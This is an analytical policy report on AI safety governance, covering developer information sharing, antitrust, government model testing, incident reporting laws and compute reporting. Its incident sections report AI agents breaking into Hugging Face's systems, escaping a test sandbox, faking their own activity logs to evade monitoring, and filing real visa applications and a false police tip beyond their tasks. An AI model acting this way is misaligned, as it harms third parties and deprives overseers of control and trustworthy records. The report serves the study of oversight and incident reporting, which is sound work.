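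Developers disclose some safety failures. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, and that Anthropic later confirmed that its models had done something similar three times. But Hugging Face could have revealed the break-in itself, so OpenAI might not have been able to keep it secret. Outsiders do not see a flaw that a company finds in its own unreleased model, so the company can more easily conceal it. Wang and colleagues' scores also suggest that companies often keep test results private, since few signatories of the White House commitments had published safety evaluations.

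This evidence fits the view that companies share information most readily when they would lose sales by staying silent. The evidence does not prove that view, because public statements are a poor guide to what companies share privately. Counting the Forum's reports in each category would be a much better test.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models and published the findings, the first exercise of its kind. Companies anticipate different problems, so one company's tests can reveal flaws in a rival's models that the rival's staff did not think to look for.

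With only two companies, free-riding is easy to spot. Each could see whether the other had done its share, and either could have called off the exercise if the other hadn't. Each also had an incentive to look hard for faults in a competitor's product, unlike an auditor hoping to be rehired. A rival may instead exaggerate what it finds, but here the other company could contest those findings and publish its own results.

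The companies tested only models already available to the public, so they could find faults that a developer had missed, but too late to stop the release. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have kept them from testing unreleased models. Commercial secrecy is at least as likely a reason, because a company that tests a rival's next model also learns what it will be competing against.

Testing in pairs becomes unwieldy as more firms join. Six developers would need 15 agreements to all test one another's models, and each would have to give five rivals access to its unreleased models. A single outside tester would need six agreements and would have no competing product.

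### The antitrust worry

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade, including those between competitors. Courts treat some of these agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms.

Sharing a list of jailbreaks is unlikely to fall into the first group, because it does not limit what anyone sells. An agreement to pause development might fall into it, because it restricts output. Felstead applied the law to four versions of a pausing scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. Under the scheme, developers stop work on similar models when one model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

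| How developers come to pause | Felstead's view of the antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone, under public pressure | Little |
| They sign a contract with each other | Considerable; a court might condemn it whatever its benefits |
| Each signs with the same auditor, who tells them when to stop | Real, but with an argument for the rule of reason |
| A law requires them to pause | None |

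Apart from a pause required by law, the safest pause under antitrust law is therefore one in which developers have made no promises. A developer that insists on an enforceable promise from its rivals before pausing takes on more legal risk.

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sets out several remedies:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. That law already applies the rule of reason to joint research and limits damages to the actual loss, instead of three times the loss. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead would add a narrow, temporary exception for safety.
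- Congress could copy the antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which may already cover some of what AI developers want to share.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue new guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They withdrew the old ones in December 2024, over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the commission.
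- Developers could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan before they carry it out.

Agency guidelines would be the quickest remedy, but they would not stop businesses and individuals, who bring most antitrust lawsuits, from suing over conduct that the agencies tolerate. Only Congress can limit what these plaintiffs may win.

Felstead thinks that most safety collaborations between AI developers would probably survive an antitrust challenge, and that uncertainty about the law is what holds developers back. His article cites no case of such a challenge. The Forum's members began to exchange warnings after a year of legal and technical preparation, so antitrust law delayed that kind of sharing but did not prevent it. The law is a more serious obstacle to joint pauses. A safe harbour would make both easier, but it would not give a company any new reason to send a report that embarrasses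 it.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a larger joint project, an industry body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they first wanted the government to oversee it. Their model is FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator that Hassabis had pointed to in July. But the law requires most brokers to belong to FINRA, and a government commission supervises it. A similar body without either feature could set good standards for its three founders and still have no power over a developer that chose not to join.

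### Government testers

The US government has tested frontier models under voluntary agreements since 2024, first through the AI Safety Institute and then through its successor, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) describes how the scheme grew. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to tests before and after release. In May 2026 the department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined, and CAISI reported completing more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models.

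A developer benefits from letting a government office test its models even if no other developer takes part, since the testers may know about threats that its own staff do not. These testing agreements therefore don't need a minimum number of members. Developers also risk less by showing an unreleased model to a government office than to a competitor.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute does similar work, also without a law requiring developers to cooperate. In April 2026 it published an evaluation of the hacking skills of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A version of that model had solved a complex simulated network that the institute built for such tests. A second government tester is useful because it may catch what the first one misses, and because it can publish when the first does not. The second reason became important in June, when, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tillipman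 cites, US officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government set up a new system.

### The order of June 2026

President Trump ordered that new system on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) tells agencies to develop secret tests for advanced hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are skilled enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days.

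The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or advance clearance of AI models. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic also welcomed it.

The NSA's test measures hacking skills, so a model that was unusually helpful with biological weapons but mediocre at hacking might not count as covered. Because the threshold is secret, a developer has to ask to find out whether its model exceeds it. Tillipman points out that nothing in the order prevents the NSA from designating a model whose developer did not ask.

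The British institute may have to wait for access to models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the US government gets its preview before any other partner. In October, it was still unclear whether the rules allow developers to share models with foreign governments at all (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

The administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies reviewed a draft at the White House on 4 August. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that most open-source developers did not see it in advance. In September, 28 organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked the president to release the framework. Their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation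 et al., 2026) accepted that some parts might need to stay secret but argued that hiding the rest favoured the largest companies. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the advocacy group Protect Democracy went to court for information about the framework. The administration was still refusing to release the framework in early November.

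Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan would leave out open models. This may be the most important reported detail, because a government can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own computers, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. If the final version keeps this exemption, the government will test only the models it can still withdraw.

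### Ninety minutes to comply

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards for public use. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States who are not lawful permanent residents. The department cited reports that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. It gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic withdrew both models for all users until 1 July.

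The department relied on export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain". One rule the department cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as Russia and China, but the order covered all foreign nationals. The rules also apply to the "release" of a technology. Fable users see the model's answers but not its weights or code, so it is doubtful that Anthropic has released the technology to them. A customer challenged the order in court on 23 June.

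The department would probably reply that people can copy a model by distillation, so giving them access amounts to handing over the technology. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign companies copy its models this way. A developer that speaks openly about distillation may therefore give the department an argument for restricting that developer's own sales.

Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. The company did not want government vetting to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Altman called the limited launch "bad news". The government approved a wider release on 8 July, and OpenAI went ahead the next day. Later that month, Google announced that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

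### Is this licensing?

The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted this when the president signed the order.

On paper, the order does not create a licensing system. Under such a system, a company may not sell its product until an official gives permission, and no American law requires this for AI models. Just Security argued in June that the courts would immediately block any attempt to impose licensing without a law authorizing it. The America First Policy Institute gives a more benign account of the order, describing it as a formal version of what developers were already doing when they gave trusted security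 experts early access.

In practice, however, the government stopped one company from selling its models and decided when another could launch. The courts were too slow to prevent either. The first lawsuit came 11 days after the order to Anthropic, and the models were back on sale eight days later. For a company losing money every day, complying is usually cheaper than suing.

It is less certain that the government was acting on a general policy. It had been in dispute with Anthropic since early 2026 over military use of the company's models, and a commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that this dispute, more than the safety flaw, explained the order. That explanation is weakened by the fact that OpenAI also had to wait, despite being on better terms with the administration. But two cases in one month are limited evidence of a general policy.

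"Licensing in practice" fairly describes what happened to the makers of the most advanced closed models that summer, but they had fewer protections than a licence normally provides. A company applying for a licence can read the standard, learn why it failed, appeal, and rely on the permission once granted. Under the order, the standard for frontier models was secret and developers had no right of appeal. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". If the exemption for open models stands, many developers face no review.

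Tillipman expects most of the pressure to come from government purchasing. An agency can give a higher rating to suppliers whose models have been through the review, and later refuse to consider any others. The government's security standard for cloud services began as guidance and became a practical requirement for selling to federal agencies. A large contractor can also require its suppliers' models to go through the review, so the requirement can reach a developer that has no government contract.

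### What a threat does to participation and candour

Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reported doubts about what companies would gain by volunteering their models. After 12 June, companies could see what they might lose by refusing, and that threat gave them an obvious reason to take part.

The record does not show how much difference this made. Five developers had signed testing agreements by May, before the order and before the action against Anthropic. But they had already watched the Pentagon label Anthropic a risk to its supply chain after the company sought limits on military use, so even the agreements of May may owe something to fear. (The Next Web reported that a federal appeals court upheld that designation in September.)

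Officials' power to block or withdraw a model could also make developers less candid. Suppose a developer finds a serious flaw in a model shortly before release. If it tells the government, there is a 30% chance that officials will block the model, at a cost to the developer of $1 billion. If it says nothing, there is a 10% chance that the flaw will come out later and officials will withdraw the model, at a cost of $2 billion. Telling the government costs $300 million on average and silence costs $200 million, so a developer that cares only about money would say nothing.

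Officials could change this in two ways. They could promise that a flaw the developer reported itself would delay the release by no more than 30 days, which would cost the developer $400 million. The average cost of reporting would then fall to $120 million. Or they could double the cost of being caught hiding a flaw, which would raise the average cost of staying silent to $400 million. A threat can make developers more honest if it targets concealment. The action against Anthropic punished the flaw, and gave other developers no reason to think that reporting one early would earn them better treatment.

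Forum members could come to share this fear. A jailbreak that a member sends to five rivals might reach the government, which in June withdrew a model because of reports of this kind. The agreement limits what recipients may do with the information, but telling the government about a dangerous flaw could count as a safety purpose. Eight days before the order to Anthropic, Meserole had asked Congress for clear rules on how agencies treat information that companies give them voluntarily. Members now have more reason to want those rules before they put anything damaging in writing.

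The nuclear industry's INPO also relied on a regulator that could close plants, but it seldom went to the regulator, and operators knew what its inspectors expected. Aviation goes further and separates the agency that collects pilots' reports of their own mistakes from the one that punishes pilots. Tillipman proposes something similar for AI. CAISI would publish common standards, accredited outside testers would apply them, and the NSA would contribute secret information about threats without deciding which models are covered. The government could still act against a dangerous model, but developers would know the standards in advance, and most of what they told the testers would stay with people who cannot stop a release.

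## AI incident databases and incident reporting

AI incident databases record what has already gone wrong with AI systems. Anyone can read the public databases, so a developer can learn from other companies' failures without reporting its own. Most entries come from people outside the companies.

### How the public databases find their cases

The AI Incident Database, the best known of its kind, invites the public to submit alleged incidents. Most submissions point to news articles, and editors decide which to publish. In 2023, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mainly rich countries, launched a monitor that searches the web for media reports of AI incidents, rather than waiting for submissions, and classifies them.

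Both therefore depend on what journalists find. A customer who gets absurd advice from a chatbot can send a newspaper a screenshot. But if an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) deletes files on its developer's own network, the staff may be the only people who ever know. Near misses rarely make the news because nobody was hurt.

Searching the news for AI incidents won't find harms that are public but that nobody has connected to AI. For example, a hospital might blame a wrong dose on a nurse's typing, when the nurse had copied the figure from an AI-written summary.

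News stories also tend to leave out what an engineer would need to prevent a similar incident, such as which safeguard failed. Wei and Heim found that the independent databases often lack this information and have little support from industry or government. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society. By contrast, the National Performance of Dams Program's database of dam failures draws on federal programmes, engineers and professional bodies. Eight of the nine hazardous industries that Wei and Heim studied have reporting systems besides independent databases.

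Different people notice different incidents. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency room in which staff reports identified new incidents most often, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers identified others. An AI developer can see its own logs but not what happened to a customer's business, so a good collection of AI incidents would need reports from both developers and customers.

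### What a count of reports can show

If N incidents occur and people report a share s of them, the number of reports is

R = s × N.

A database shows only R, the number of reported incidents. If R is 45, there may have been 50 incidents with 90% reported, or 450 with 10% reported. The table uses invented numbers to show how R can mislead over time.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 200 | 150 |
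| Share reported | 10% | 30% |
| Reports | 20 | 45 |
| Tasks done by AI | 100 million | 300 million |
| Incidents per million tasks | 2 | 0.5 |

Reports more than doubled, although incidents fell by a quarter and the rate per task fell by three-quarters. A new law requiring companies to report incidents would have much the same effect on the count. A rise in reports the year after such a law takes effect is therefore a poor reason to think AI has become either more or less dangerous, since reports would also rise if the share of incidents reported stayed the same and incidents multiplied.

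The share of incidents reported equals the share that somebody detects multiplied by the share of detected incidents that somebody reports. Suppose a careful developer has 10 incidents and detects 8, while a careless one has 40 and detects 4. If both report every incident they detect, the careful developer appears twice as dangerous. Ranking companies by their number of reports would therefore punish the one with better monitoring.

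Comparing two lists of incidents can give an estimate of how many are missing from both. Suppose a news monitor lists 60 incidents, companies report 40, and 20 are on both lists. The companies reported a third of the incidents in the news. If they also reported a third of all incidents, there were 120 in total, of which 40 are on neither list. The method works only if appearing on one list does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both rely on press coverage, so their overlap would be large and the estimate of missing incidents much too low. Reports that the law requires companies to file would make a better second list.

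### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI models could hack, and had switched off some safety filters to do so. The agents being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack another company.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach by an autonomous AI agent |
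| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that the agents were its own |
| 10 August | A California official says the breach fell below the reporting threshold |
| Late August | Outside investigators publish a report |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing. OpenAI could therefore hardly have kept the breach secret.

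OpenAI's wider record of disclosure is mixed. On 20 July it revealed that it had paused another unreleased model, which had got out of its test environment and posted on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. But in September, Reuters linked the company to a May incident it had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases of unauthorised access by their models. As KQED pointed out in July, other developers may have had incidents without disclosing them.

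### Why California did not require a report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, the office's Jonathan Snow testified that a breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. A spokesperson later said the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

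Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain how the definition works. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage. The fourth category needs no injury, but three conditions must all hold:

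- the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring;
- it did so outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour;
- the incident demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

KQED read the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagreed, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to see whether agents would attack a real company. They thought the breach arguably met the second condition. They were less sure about deception, as nobody outside OpenAI knew in July whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

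That changed in late August, after the hearing, when investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This looks a lot like deceiving the developer's monitoring. The third condition is still hard to meet, because this breach is far removed from the mass casualties the law addresses. The officials' conclusion was defensible when they gave it, but the investigators' report weakened the case for it a few weeks later.

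The rule is flawed because California could not tell whether OpenAI had to report until it knew whether the agents had deceived the company. The state got that information only because OpenAI chose to let outsiders investigate. Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on facts a developer knows immediately, such as that a model did something unexpected or that a safeguard failed.

OpenAI also told law enforcement, according to KQED, and notified authorities in the European Union, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by the think tank GovAI. GovAI notes that EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

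### What the investigation could not examine

OpenAI concluded that it needed better alignment, stronger protections during tests, and closer monitoring of internal tests. METR and Redwood found that around 700 agents had joined the attack, and warned that future AI could outsmart its developers.

The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, the extent of its security failures, or how well it had investigated and fixed them. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, praised the report but pointed out that it contained little about OpenAI's organisational failures.

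Those answers would have been useful to other developers, who need to know how the company discovered the breach, how long that took, and which early signs its staff missed if they want to avoid a similar one. California's law would not have required the company to disclose these details even if it had applied, because it requires little more than a date and a brief summary.

A stronger law might have covered the breach. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required leading developers to undergo annual outside audits and have a way to shut their models down. Wiener believes the bill would have covered the breach. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody can test the claim, but an auditor with a legal right of entry would at least not have had to accept OpenAI's limits on what to examine.

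### Anthropic's disclosures in October

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by models it was testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two of them. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

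In the other case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised a delay of about two months.

Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew what had happened, so a rule that gives companies 15 days from discovery to file a report would barely have shortened it. Suppose one developer checks its agents' activity every day and another every 90 days. If both report 15 days after discovery, both comply, but the first developer's victims hear within about 16 days, while the second's may wait 105. A deadline that starts at discovery therefore needs a separate requirement to monitor.

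Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government. It could have stayed silent more easily than OpenAI could in July, since, as far as anyone knows, neither the State Department nor the police had publicly identified its models. But it was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and companies that do so can be sued over problems they concealed from investors, which may partly explain its candour.

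### Duties in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but must notify law enforcement within 24 hours if they identify imminent harm. Large developers must also regularly send the state assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

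The state must also give the public a way to report incidents, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. This could help when a victim notices a problem before the developer does, as Hugging Face did.

Incident reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Because there are so few large developers, readers may be able to guess which company a summary describes, especially if the press has covered the incident.

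New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of California's 15 days. Arnold and Llerena point out that it defines such an incident exactly as California does, and so does Illinois's SB 315. Because the definition is shared, developers only have to classify an event once, but an incident like the Hugging Face breach could fall outside all three laws.

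The EU AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents". For developers of general-purpose models, the details are in a voluntary code of practice that helps them comply with the Act. The code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, so it fits the Hugging Face case better than California's definition does. As the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, summarises it, a developer that signs the code must:

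1. report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity;
2. send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident;
3. file a final report within 60 days after that;
4. keep the records for at least five years.

The reports must describe the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause, which is far more than California requires. Developers must also look for incidents in the press, research papers and databases, and give users a clear way to report them.

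China has required AI providers to report unlawful content to the authorities since 2023, but that rule is mainly meant to control information, not to collect reports of accidents with advanced models.

It is hard to tell how well companies comply. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no public framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI told the institute that it had internal plans for responding to incidents, so a company without a public framework may still have been prepared. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the Office of Emergency Services has no reports on file, that could mean that no critical incident has occurred or that one occurred and nobody reported it.

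### The federal guidance of October 2026

After Anthropic's disclosures, the White House task force following up on the Joint Commitment said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. A day later, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the part of the Commerce Department that houses the government's AI testing centre. Pre-release models and those with reduced safeguards are a particular concern (gHale, 2026, *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*), and the Hugging Face breach involved both.

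The guidance uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for advanced AI. In a control incident, an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and that breaks its operator's limits or undermines measures meant to keep humans in charge. Actions that the operator or an attacker directed do not count. An event can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

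In a control incident, the AI system causes the problem, whereas in a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as the one at Hugging Face was. The visa applications look like only a control incident, since the model used an ordinary public form and did not break into any system.

The table applies SB 53 and the guidance to five events. Except for the state's view of the Hugging Face breach, the answers are a plain reading of the two definitions, not official rulings.

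| Event | Must the developer report it under SB 53? | Control incident under the guidance? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | No, according to the state | Yes |
| Visa applications | Almost certainly not | Yes |
| False tip to police | Almost certainly not | Probably |
| A safeguard stops an agent just before it leaves a test | Very unlikely | Near miss |
| An attacker tricks an agent into stealing data | Probably only if someone is hurt | No |

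The voluntary definition therefore covers much more than the compulsory one. It also avoids the worst problem with SB 53's fourth category, because a developer can usually tell that an agent has exceeded its instructions without first deciding whether the agent was deceptive.

The guidance recommends ten practices, including limiting what agents can reach, monitoring them, preserving evidence, keeping logs that an agent cannot alter, and finding the root cause before restarting. The last three are to coordinate with the people affected, notify the government, and share information publicly. Developers can report incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA, and CISA.

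Two problems could limit what those channels produce. Each developer sets its own criteria for how severe an incident is, and the agencies have left a common scoring system for later. One company might report every blocked attempt to reach the internet while another reported only break-ins, so their totals would not be comparable. A developer that reports a near miss to the NSA is also telling the agency that decides which models the June 2026 order covers. Aviation avoids this conflict by sending pilots' reports to NASA rather than to their regulator.

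### Should near misses be compulsory?

GovAI recommended in September that governments extend compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It would also:

- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- require more reliable ways to tell which agent did what, and specify the data developers must keep;
- pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports;
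- make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do, and share the lessons across the industry.

The Frontier Model Forum had taken a different view in May, arguing that compulsory reporting should have precise definitions tied to concrete harms or thresholds, and that voluntary sharing suits near misses and minor events better. If the law covers too much, officials may overlook a serious warning among hundreds of trivial ones. Vague terms would also lead companies to report different things. The argument could still be right even though the Forum's members have an interest in keeping the duty narrow, since they would have to file these reports.

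The amount of noise would depend on what counts as a near miss. Suppose a developer runs 10 million agent tasks a month and its safeguards block one attempted breach of the rules in every 10,000 tasks, or 1,000 a month. Reporting each one separately would waste time and make the important ones hard to find. But the developer could file a monthly table of totals and a full report on, say, each of the three that came closest to causing harm. Arnold and Llerena suggest something similar, with periodic reporting and the option to combine and anonymise reports.

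The strongest argument against relying on voluntary sharing for near misses is that outsiders have no other way to discover them. A break-in has a victim who may go public, but a near miss does not, so rivals cannot learn from it if the developer stays silent. The Forum's channel could carry such warnings, but only among its six members.

The Forum argues more convincingly that a company required to explain an incident within days may send a hasty and mistaken account. The EU code addresses this by requiring an early report followed by updates, and Arnold and Llerena similarly propose a short notice followed by a full account. The Forum also cautions that an agency can collect reports without being able to respond to them. A state emergency office that receives a detailed account of an agent's behaviour needs staff who can understand it and the right to pass it on. Some state laws restrict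 the sharing of what developers tell the state about their internal use of AI. Arnold and Llerena find these restrictions hard to justify if the information bears on national security.

Since the breach, California has moved towards GovAI's position. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom signed laws on AI auditors and on independent organisations that check AI models. He then ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws, citing agents that had defeated their developers' security measures (State of California, 2026, *Executive Order N-9-26*).

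The review recommended in November that California expand incident reporting, require independent testing during training as well as after release, and gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are recommendations, and the existing threshold still applies.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, defended SB 53 for staying narrow and basing its rules on demonstrated risks. Reporting near misses fits that aim because it is one of the easiest ways to find out which risks are real. Requiring approval for each stage of training would be a much larger step.

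### Candour and liability

A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards were too weak. Hoefer observes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information.

OpenAI's experience shows the legal risk of disclosing an incident. After the company identified itself as the source of the Hugging Face breach, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation. He then subpoenaed the company (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*) and sued it on 16 November. He called the breach "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and alleged that the company had misled the public about how unsafe its products were. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*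 (Bonk, 2026) quotes his claim that OpenAI made agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary" to protect users adequately.

Although the suit is about OpenAI's security and public statements, not its decision to disclose, another developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that saying less gives a prosecutor less material to use. Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. SB 53's penalty does little to change this, because the fine of up to $1 million for failing to report may be much smaller than the cost of defending a lawsuit that the report helps to start.

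A safe harbour can protect a company's incident report while leaving the company liable for the harm. For example, a law could bar plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but let them prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. Engineers could then write frankly about their mistakes, and victims would keep their claims. Complete immunity would be unfair to Hugging Face, which did nothing to cause the breach, and a company that could escape all liability by filing a report would have less reason to prevent the next one.

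Reports of near misses are easier to protect because there is no victim to compensate. Aviation's reporting system similarly waives penalties for many inadvertent violations but not for accidents. A comparable rule for AI would protect a developer that reported an agent stopped before leaving its test environment, but not one whose agent had broken into another company's systems. The rule would also exclude deliberate risk-taking, though this is harder to define when a developer knowingly switches off safety filters to run a test.

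A safe harbour may still produce few reports if it only reduces the legal risk of reporting. Most members left the US government's scheme for sharing cyber threat indicators despite legal protection for doing so. This is a reason to combine protection with a duty to report, as GovAI proposes, and to test the combination on a small scale first.

Lawmakers would also have to avoid rewarding ignorance. If both the duty to report and the risk of a lawsuit grow with what a company knows, the company has an incentive to look less closely. Arnold and Llerena raise the same problem with risk assessments, which companies may skip or weaken if the findings trigger a duty to report. Lawmakers could therefore limit a safe harbour to developers that keep complete logs and review them at set intervals. With monthly reviews, Anthropic would probably have found the false police tip in August instead of late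 September.

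## Compute reporting, the EU code of practice and the case for mandates

A compute report can reach a government while the developer is still training the model, whereas an incident report comes only after something has gone wrong. The United States required compute reports from 2023 until January 2025, and the European Union (EU) requires them now.

### Why governments count compute

Before there is a model to test, its developer can estimate how much compute training will take. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so the estimate gives officials a rough early warning and time to ask about security before there are finished weights to steal.

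Large training runs are also expensive, which keeps the number of developers that report small. Suppose a chip can perform 1,000 trillion operations a second, averages 400 trillion in practice and costs $2 an hour to rent. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 20,000 of these chips for about 145 days and cost about $139 million. A run of 10²⁵ would cost about $14 million.

Suppose 1,000 companies train models but only five can afford runs above the compute threshold. If those five report, only 0.5% of developers participate, but every run above the threshold is covered. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) put the actual number of frontier labs at roughly five. Compute reporting also has no participation threshold, because a report on one company's run is useful even if the others send nothing.

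However, companies have little to gain from reporting compute voluntarily. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose that developers receive safety information from each other only if they contribute some, which would stop free-riding. But under this proposal, details of training runs would go only to governments because they are commercially sensitive, so a developer that reported its compute would not see its rivals' figures in return. Sharing those figures among developers could even make the race more dangerous, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Compute reporting therefore probably needs a law, even though reciprocity can reward companies for sharing information such as jailbreaks.

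### The American duty and its end

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Kolt and colleagues, the companies had to report on the training, on who held the model weights, and on the results of red-teaming. For models trained mainly on genetic sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations, because a specialised biology model might be dangerous at a much smaller size.

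Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second. Such a cluster would need 100,000 of the chips in the example and could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. Officials would have known which companies were able to train a very large model, as well as which ones said they were doing it.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, which it expected to apply to at most 15 companies. President Trump revoked the underlying executive order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule. Few if any models had passed the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations by then, so the reporting duty ended just as developers were about to reach it.

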